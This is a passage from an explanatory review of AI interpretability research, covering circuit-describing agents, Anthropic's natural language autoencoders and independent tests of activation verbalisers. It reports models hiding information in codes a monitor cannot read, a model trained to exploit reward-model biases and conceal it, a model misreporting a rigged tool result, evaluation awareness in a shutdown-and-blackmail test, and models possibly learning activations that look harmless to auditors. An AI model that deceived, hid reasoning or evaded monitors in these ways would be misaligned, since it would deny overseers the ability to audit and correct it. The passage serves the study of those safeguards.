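Still, careful experiments are only valuable if they lead to better descriptions, and we can't tell from these scores whether they did. The agent's descriptions may have been more accurate than the baseline's in ways that a choice among a few published answers couldn't reveal, or the standard results may already have contained everything Claude could use.

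### Remembering instead of investigating

Claude might also have memorized the answers beforehand. The researchers asked it to list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and say what each does, without running experiments or using the web. It named the 2022 paper and described the circuit in detail. In the answer they reproduce, Claude put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups but also included two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though it got the paper's title wrong.

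The agent's ordinary output contained little evidence of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. The baseline's description of one head used the term "name mover", but most descriptions did not use the paper's vocabulary. Claude could recite most of the published answers, yet neither system reproduced them perfectly. A score below 100% is therefore no evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

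Claude could also make good guesses. It wrote that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit and could not name its heads, but it suggested that some heads would link objects to boxes, others would use the question to find the right box, and later ones would copy the object to the end. The published analysis found broadly the same thing. Anyone who understands the task and knows a little about transformers could make a similar guess, and because there are so few published groups, a guess will often match one.

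To see whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results. They shuffled the numbers in each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are completely scrambled. Suppose a head's attention to "Mary", "John", "store" and "gave" is (0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04), and shuffling turns this into (0.06, 0.80, 0.04, 0.10). With α = 0.7, Claude would see

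(0.28, 0.59, 0.05, 0.08)

The head would wrongly appear to attend mostly to John. The researchers did this only for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with α at 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1. The scores hardly changed when α was below about 0.7, but both the agent and the baseline did much worse above that level.

If Claude had simply written down what it remembered, scrambling the results wouldn't have mattered, so the experiments clearly affected its answers. But this doesn't show that Claude could have reached the right answers without its memory. Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so scrambled results could have made its answers worse even though its memory may have helped when the results were real.

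The flat part of the curve is just as hard to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have recovered the pattern from the shuffled results. Shuffling each result differently would move the false peak from sentence to sentence, while "Mary" would keep a moderate value in all of them. Haklay and colleagues mention both possibilities and conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

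A cleaner test would use circuits that Claude could not have read about. Researchers could withhold a new analysis until the agent had finished, or train GPT-2 again from different random weights, so that different heads would probably do the jobs. Schwettmann and colleagues' functions also meet this requirement because a program can always generate new ones, but they are much simpler than a circuit in a language model.

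### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A grouping is good if the heads within each group are interchangeable and heads from different groups are not.

They make two exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the weights that determine where a head looks (its KQ circuit), and the other exchanges the weights that determine what it writes once it has looked there (its OV circuit). After each exchange, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with average *M* is

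JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The distance between heads *h₁* and *h₂* is then

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Suppose the model originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and exchanging the KQ weights changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.063, and its square root, 0.25, is the distance for the KQ weights. If the distance for the OV weights is 0.15, the overall distance is the average of the two, 0.20. The researchers measured each distance on 40 examples.

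The silhouette score turns these distances into a grade for a grouping. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.25, the score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. A head in the wrong group might have these distances swapped and score −0.6. The grade for the grouping is the average score of all its heads.

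| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average | Agreement with published groups (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
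| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The greater-than task is missing, presumably because the measure covers only attention heads and all eight of them belong to one published group.

Random groups, used as a baseline, scored lowest on every task. The published groups scored above zero on all of them, though only barely on coloured objects. The agent's groups scored better than random but mostly close to zero, and on entity tracking even its best run scored far below the published groups. The best of its fifteen runs on acronyms beat the published groups, but the average score across those runs was slightly negative.

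The last column shows whether groupings with better silhouette scores also agreed more closely with the published groups. It uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares every pair of groupings. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.74 means that the two measures ranked about 87% of pairs in the same order, and 0.03 means about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The silhouette score therefore tracked agreement with the published groups well for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, but hardly at all for the same task in Pythia.

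One possible reason is that four of Pythia's seven published groups contain a single head. Such a head has no others in its group to be interchangeable with, and its silhouette score is zero by convention. Another possible reason is that the published groups are wrong. The doubtful "previous-token" head comes from this task. The measure was supposed to avoid relying on published answers, but when it disagrees with them, researchers can't tell from the scores which is right.

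Interchangeability is also an imperfect sign of a shared function. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, which could matter in a circuit with 64 heads. Two heads that do the same job in different layers may not work in each other's place, because the layers can represent information differently. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. For now, it may be most useful for choosing among runs, since both systems' results varied greatly from run to run.

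### Testing the words

The silhouette score does not test the descriptions, because its calculation uses only the groups. If Claude swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the heads that detect repeated names, the score would stay the same. Someone who used the descriptions to decide which heads to edit would then edit the wrong ones.

The check on the "value fetchers" comes closer to what is needed. The researchers worked out what the description implied about attention, promoted words and the effect of patching, then tested each prediction on 500 examples. The test needs no published answer or judge model, and when a prediction fails, a person can understand what went wrong. The hard part is turning a description into predictions, as Huang and colleagues had already found.

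People can also place some trust in a score if it predicts practical success. Singh and colleagues found that their readability scores correlated strongly with agents' performance in complete data analyses, though they want future tests to hold up better against more sophisticated agents. Haklay and colleagues did not run a comparable test, such as checking whether people given higher-scoring descriptions are better at changing a model's behaviour.

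Some newer agents write prompts, read the target model's answers and describe its behaviour without looking inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that tools for reading activations, including verbalisers, have so far given agents no clear advantage. An agent without such tools would be a useful control for circuit analysis. If it matched the published descriptions as often as Haklay and colleagues' agent did, those matches would not be evidence that their agent had learned anything from the model's internals.

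## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

Haklay and colleagues' agent had to run experiments to find out what a part of a network does. A verbaliser instead takes an activation as input and describes it directly in words. Earlier verbalisers learned from examples with known answers, so researchers could train them only on properties they already knew how to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a verbaliser that learns without such answers. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested it on several of the company's Claude models.

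A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text, then turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the second activation resemble the first. The text can therefore include information nobody thought to ask about, but many of its claims also can't be checked against known answers.

### From numbers to words and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The researchers prompt one copy, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in four or five short passages, and they insert the activation itself into the prompt where an ordinary token would go. The verbaliser then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.

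The other copy is the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation but not the original text. A learned formula then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Write *h* for the original activation, *z* for the explanation and *R(z)* for the reconstruction. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both copies to reduce

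L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that always outputs the average, whatever the explanation. If that baseline error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. FVE measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original, so 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the explanation is true.

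The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical reward. Suppose it writes three explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write text like the third and less likely to write text like the first. The same step also adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on all three. A penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start helps keep the verbaliser's text fluent.

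### Starting from Claude's guesses

This process can't usefully start with two plain copies of the target model. A language model has never received an activation from its later layers in place of a token, so the verbaliser writes nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose, so the text was carrying information between the two copies in a form no person could read.

The researchers therefore gave both copies preliminary training on summaries. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. One text about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle and noted that the word "Joseon" had to be completed next. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce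 such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

This typically produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps added about the same amount.

The prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ended, so Claude's responses were not quite summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so the verbaliser was first trained on guesses about what a model might represent. After this training, its explanations would sound insightful even if it had learned little about activations.

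The loss doesn't reward explanations for being true or readable, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could get a perfect score by using a private code. The warm start makes such a code less likely, but it doesn't stop false explanations from scoring well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an outside test in which an NLA warm-started on deliberately false summaries reached nearly the same FVE as one with a normal warm start, even though almost all of its claims were false.

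### Looking for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations became more informative with five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain. Performance rose during training for the NLAs of all three models they studied, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, though. The Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions, so it already had most of this ability after the warm start. It also had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, although differences between the target models make that comparison hard to interpret. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores show progress within a training run but don't establish that the NLA is the best tool for these tasks.

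They then looked for steganography by altering the explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstructor did. If the verbaliser hid information in the order of its passages, shuffling them would destroy it. Paraphrasing would destroy a code based on the choice of synonyms, and translating into French would destroy one based on English spelling. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued.

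Two other changes lowered it substantially. One removed the explanation's contradictions, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The damage may also have increased late in training. The researchers don't regard this as clear evidence of steganography, because both changes remove information that the words convey openly. That argument is persuasive for the condensed version, but the other result is harder to explain, because it suggests that the reconstructor was getting useful information from statements that could not all be true. Such statements may still be informative without steganography. If an explanation claims that a text comes from a cookbook and also from a diet website, at least one claim may be false, but both indicate that the text is about food.

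These tests would also miss a code that works through meaning. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a coronation" for every kind of court ceremony, and the reconstructor learns to interpret it that way. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a coronation, so the FVE would not drop much even though the text misled readers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that NLAs trained on small artificial tasks came to depend on false statements in this way.

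Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to steganography, though they didn't see it in their warm-started runs. They also considered whether the verbaliser would simply copy out the input. It sometimes quotes a sentence, but it can't reproduce everything because they trained it on activations from texts longer than its explanations.

Writing quality fell steadily during training. This is unsurprising because the reward depended only on reconstruction, but part of the decline may be avoidable. The researchers had based the reward on the logarithm of the reconstruction error, for a technical reason that no longer applied. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

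### True themes and false details

The explanations also contained many false statements. To study them, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, then had Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that could be checked against each text and judge whether they were true. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, an NLA might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

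The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved substantially. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting a claim more if it recurs across nearby tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. However, neighbouring activations are similar, so the ten explanations are not independent, and one misreading could easily appear in several of them.

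A more automatic check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Suppose deleting "this is Korean history" raises the error from 0.15 to 0.20, while deleting the name of the invented king raises it only to 0.16. The first claim was evidently more useful to the reconstructor. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual explanations were too noisy for the researchers to rely on. The test is also biased, because deleting a false claim raised the error more if the claim was related to the text. The wrong king's name, for example, still helps the reconstructor by indicating the right dynasty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation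 correctly.

All of these rates are for claims that a person can check by reading the input, such as that a text is about Korean history. They may not apply to claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims that make an NLA worth using.

### Why an early Claude answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One answered in Russian after a user mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and they suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not needed to trigger the switch.

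They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the explanations for language names. In each case, the language the model eventually used appeared well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. If the NLA had named foreign languages at random, the others would have appeared too.

The pattern suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

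Anyone with access to the data can confirm this finding without trusting the verbaliser. The NLA suggested where to look, and this would have been just as useful if half of its other statements had been false. The finding doesn't quite prove that the faulty examples caused the switching, which would require a further step such as retraining the model without them.

The case also shows the advantage of a tool that works without a question. Researchers could have asked a question-answering verbaliser whether the model thought the user was Russian, but only if they had already suspected it. Even then, the question itself might have prompted a "yes".

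### Editing an explanation to change the output

In other cases the researchers used interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of the line mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text). They then added this difference to the model's own activation:

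h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit had put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so it might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions to the model showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and repeated the procedure. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of activation, although the edited text contained no instruction to do so. But the original behaviour was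 fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbaliser. They show that the reconstructor can turn a difference between two texts into a change that affects the model sensibly. But a person could have written both texts, so the experiments don't show that every statement in the original explanation accurately described the activation.

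In a third case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. The researchers found the same thing with a different interpretability method, which traced the influence of sparse autoencoder features on the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active when the model read the question. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported result and not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone.

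### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers put models through simulated emergencies to see how they would behave in real ones. The results are less informative if a model behaves better because it recognises the simulation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In one conversation its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

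Nobody could check this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the circumstances in three ways that should make a model more or less suspicious, then checked whether the NLA's explanations changed to match.

For each conversation, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. A judge model classified whether each explanation indicated awareness of being tested, and one such explanation was enough to flag the conversation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the judge's on 97% of them.

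The researchers first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The NLA also flagged two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, but both were about designing tests.

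The second method was to change the activations. The researchers found a direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with one that didn't, then added that direction to the activations or subtracted it. On all six tests they tried, adding the direction raised the number of flagged conversations and subtracting it lowered the number.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help identifying the result. The share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

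Each method has a weakness that the others partly cover. Real conversations and rewritten prompts differ from tests both in their wording and in how suspicious they might make a model. Since the verbaliser is a complete language model, it might respond to the style of an exam question and write "benchmark" even if the target model had not concluded that it was being tested. Changing the activations does not change the prompt's wording, but the researchers took the direction from prompts about being tested, so it is less surprising that the verbaliser then wrote about tests. Together, the three results are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with something like suspicion, but much weaker evidence about any single conversation.

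The percentages also depend heavily on the rule for flagging. If each explanation mentions a test with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a conversation is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *q* is 0.1%, and about 39% when *q* is 1%. It would reach 26% if only about 0.6% of explanations mentioned a test. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions. In the blackmail test, the figure was too low. Suspicion appeared in the model's output more often than the NLA detected it, because 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom included the relevant passage, and even explanations at neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

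A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could work out an answer only when asked, or could lie. They accept that a probe might avoid both problems just as well as an NLA.

### Finding a planted motive

The researchers also tested whether an NLA helps uncover a secret they already knew. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained, for an earlier study, to give answers that its reward model would score highly. A reward model scores answers during training in place of human raters. Anthropic first trained Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to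 hide that it was doing so.

An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search its training data, use a sparse autoencoder or use an NLA. The agent succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Finding a behavior, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

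Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a partial exception to the results in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which reported no clear advantage for agents that read activations. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases".

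The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained it on general text without the invented documents. An autoencoder learns features for concepts that are common in its training text, so this one was unlikely to learn a feature for reward-model bias. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but an auditor who didn't know the secret might not have those documents.

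The NLA's training text didn't include the documents either, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the target, which had learned from them. The verbaliser could therefore have decoded the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or it could have decoded only chocolate and added the rest from what it had already learned. Either would reveal something about what the target had learned, but only the first would show that the target was representing reward-model bias while it wrote the recipe. Training a verbaliser from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish between them.

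The success also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, as in the tests of informativeness, mentioned some of the biases but not the reward model. An auditor without that earlier work could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

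When agents could search all of the training data, an NLA again raised their success rate. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, they found the invented documents quickly, and the NLA didn't help. The NLA was mainly useful for connecting a behaviour to its cause, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents discovered.

At a success rate of 13%, about seven audits in eight would still fail. If ten audits succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. But an auditor who didn't already know the secret would have no simple way to tell which of the ten reports, if any, were right.

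### The limitations and the announcement

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list confabulation first among the method's limitations. They describe NLAs as "blackboxes by construction", because nobody can tell which aspects of an activation led to a particular statement. The verbaliser may add its own inferences, and the loss permits explanations that only appear to be interpretable. A model might also be unable to put some information into words, such as a secret trigger for bad behaviour that other methods could detect.

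NLAs also take a lot of computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens of text, too much for a person to realistically read and check.

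Anthropic's researchers recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that if developers rewarded a model during training whenever the explanations of its activations looked harmless, the model might learn to produce activations that the verbaliser describes as harmless. That would make the tool less useful for audits.

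The public announcement, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", made stronger claims than the paper. The paper says the explanations "suggest" that a model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, while the announcement says NLAs revealed that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection. The announcement explains that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't mention that the verbaliser was first trained on Claude's guesses.

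It discusses limitations near the end. Anthropic says the most important one is that explanations can be wrong, describes an NLA that invented a phrase about a white jacket, and adds that false claims about a model's reasoning would be harder to catch. It also mentions the cost and describes the auditing test as a toy model. But it says NLAs "sometimes" make false claims and gives no rates, although most of the Opus NLA's claims about names and details were false. It also leaves out the black-box problem. The critic who argued that trust should fall as tools become more complex says Anthropic's video about the method mentioned no limitations. The critic also found people online concluding that researchers could now verify whether a model was scheming.

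## Independent tests of models that put activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a tool they had built themselves. Outside researchers have also tested verbalisers, mostly on small open models, and have reached less favourable conclusions. They mainly ask where a verbaliser's answer comes from. It may come from the activation, but the verbaliser might also recover the input text and answer from that, or draw on what it learned in its own training.

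Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods that answer questions about activations. In LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, a language model called the verbaliser receives the target model's activations for every input token at one layer, along with a question such as "What is the name of the city?" It is trained on questions with known answers to produce the answer from the activations. Patchscopes needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target model. Researchers insert a single token's activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the copy completes the sentence.

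Activation oracles are a more general form of LatentQA, trained to answer arbitrary questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues found their oracles could handle material very different from their training data. The oracles could also recover secrets that a target model had learned through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), although the secrets appeared nowhere in the conversation.

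### Could the text alone have given the answer?

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A verbaliser is only worth using if it provides some privileged information. To see whether the usual tests require any, the researchers took six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalisers, on topics such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to answer "dollar" from the activations.

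They then gave the verbaliser's underlying model the text and the question, without any activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only control was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the LatentQA verbaliser. For Ministral 8B, another open model, the control scored 68% and LatentQA 61%. Patchscopes scored only 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral, even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and was marked right if any of them was correct.

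The LatentQA verbaliser must have used the activations to identify the country, since it had no other source for that information. But the activations only had to convey "United States", and the verbaliser could supply "dollar" from its own training. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that the verbaliser read the currency from the target model's activations.

A second experiment made this explanation more plausible. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into the text that had produced them. They gave the recovered text to a copy of Llama that had never been trained to read activations, and asked it the same questions. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a LatentQA verbaliser reading the same layer. The activations evidently contained enough of the input for Llama to answer most of the questions from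 the recovered text. The experiment could not show whether the verbaliser also answered by recovering the input.

One way to separate the two models' knowledge would be to use an unrelated model as the verbaliser, but when the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored only 8% on average. For now, the verbalisers that work best are copies of the target, and their knowledge is the hardest to tell apart from the target's.

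### Facts about people who don't exist

Li and colleagues therefore gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They wrote biographies of invented people and interviews with them, and fine-tuned only the target on these texts. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. If the verbaliser could name a person's favourite drink from the target's activations, the answer would presumably have come from the target.

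This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions, because a name can reveal a lot about a person. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes associated with the name, so someone with an Italian name might come from Italy and like pasta. The second shuffles the attributes among the people. The third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, uses made-up names and attributes, which nobody could guess. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

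| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The text-only control also does fairly well in the first row, so the results there are weak evidence of success. The LatentQA verbaliser had the further advantage of having learned to answer briefly, since a right answer only counted if it came within the first few words. Its accuracy falls almost to zero once the stereotypes no longer help. When it read activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because there are few common ones and it had many attempts.

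In the reverse test, the researchers taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target, so a faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report. The LatentQA verbaliser was still right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Its accuracy seems to have depended more on whether it had been taught the facts than on whether the target had.

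The zeros in the last row may also reflect how little information the activations contained. A target that can correctly state someone's favourite drink doesn't necessarily represent it when it processes the name. In a larger version of the fantasy dataset, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. So the verbalisers may have failed partly because the information was hard to extract by any method. Even so, a good verbaliser would output that the answer was unclear instead of giving a wrong one. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalisers might do better.

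### A secret that is not in the text

Critics have raised much the same doubt, which they call text inversion, about every method that puts activations into words. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) attributes the objection to Jakkli and colleagues (2026). A verbaliser that has learned to predict the words around an activation can answer by rewriting the text the target was reading. Its output will look like insight into the target, although anyone with the transcript could have written it.

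Denamganaï's review cites evidence that this is a large part of what natural language autoencoders do. Anurin studied the publicly released ones and concluded that they mostly summarise their input. Another model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for the first model, although reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If the explanations had mainly described something peculiar to the first model, they should have been of little use to the second.

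Torrielli and colleagues also describe a test whose result text inversion cannot explain. They made twelve models by fine-tuning three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied each original model's natural language autoencoder, without retraining it, to the three fine-tuned copies. The autoencoders' explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of the tokens.

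The key comparison is between three copies of the same model, each fine-tuned to have a different secret word, reading the same text. The user's message asked for the secret and contained none of the three words. At the tokens of that message, the explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text was identical and the verbaliser had not been through the fine-tuning that introduced the secrets, so the difference must have come from the activations.

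This is the best independent evidence that a verbaliser can provide privileged information, and it doesn't contradict the PersonaQA results. Fine-tuning had given each copy a single secret, which was relevant throughout the conversation and was an ordinary word the verbaliser already knew. The fantasy dataset required one of many facts, expressed in words the verbaliser had never seen. Most of what an auditor wants to know probably falls between these two cases. A hidden aim might influence a whole conversation, as the secret word did, but a single noun would seldom be enough to describe it.

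An open-ended audit is harder still, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. According to Denamganaï, *AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Agents investigating these models did better with tools that only converse with the model than with tools that read its activations, including activation oracles. Some tools that worked well on their own failed once an agent had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. But in Anthropic's own audit, agents without access to the training data did better when they had a natural language autoencoder.

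### Identifying an activation without describing it

A verbaliser can pass its usual tests with a poor description even if it uses only the activation. Chalnev, who independently proposed a method like Anthropic's, tested whether each explanation could be matched to its own activation among 1,000 candidates. According to Denamganaï, the match was correct 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that converting activations to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

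About ten yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one item in 1,000 if each question divides the candidates in half, independently of the others, because ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The questions might be whether the text is in English, whether it contains a number, or whether it is a recipe. Someone could answer all ten correctly without knowing what the activation does in the model.

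With more facts, retrieval can succeed even if some of them are wrong. Suppose an explanation contains thirty facts, three of them false. The right candidate then matches 27 of the thirty, whereas a random candidate matches about 15. The chance that at least one of the other 999 candidates matches 27 or more is only about 0.4%, so retrieval would be nearly perfect even though a tenth of the explanation was false.

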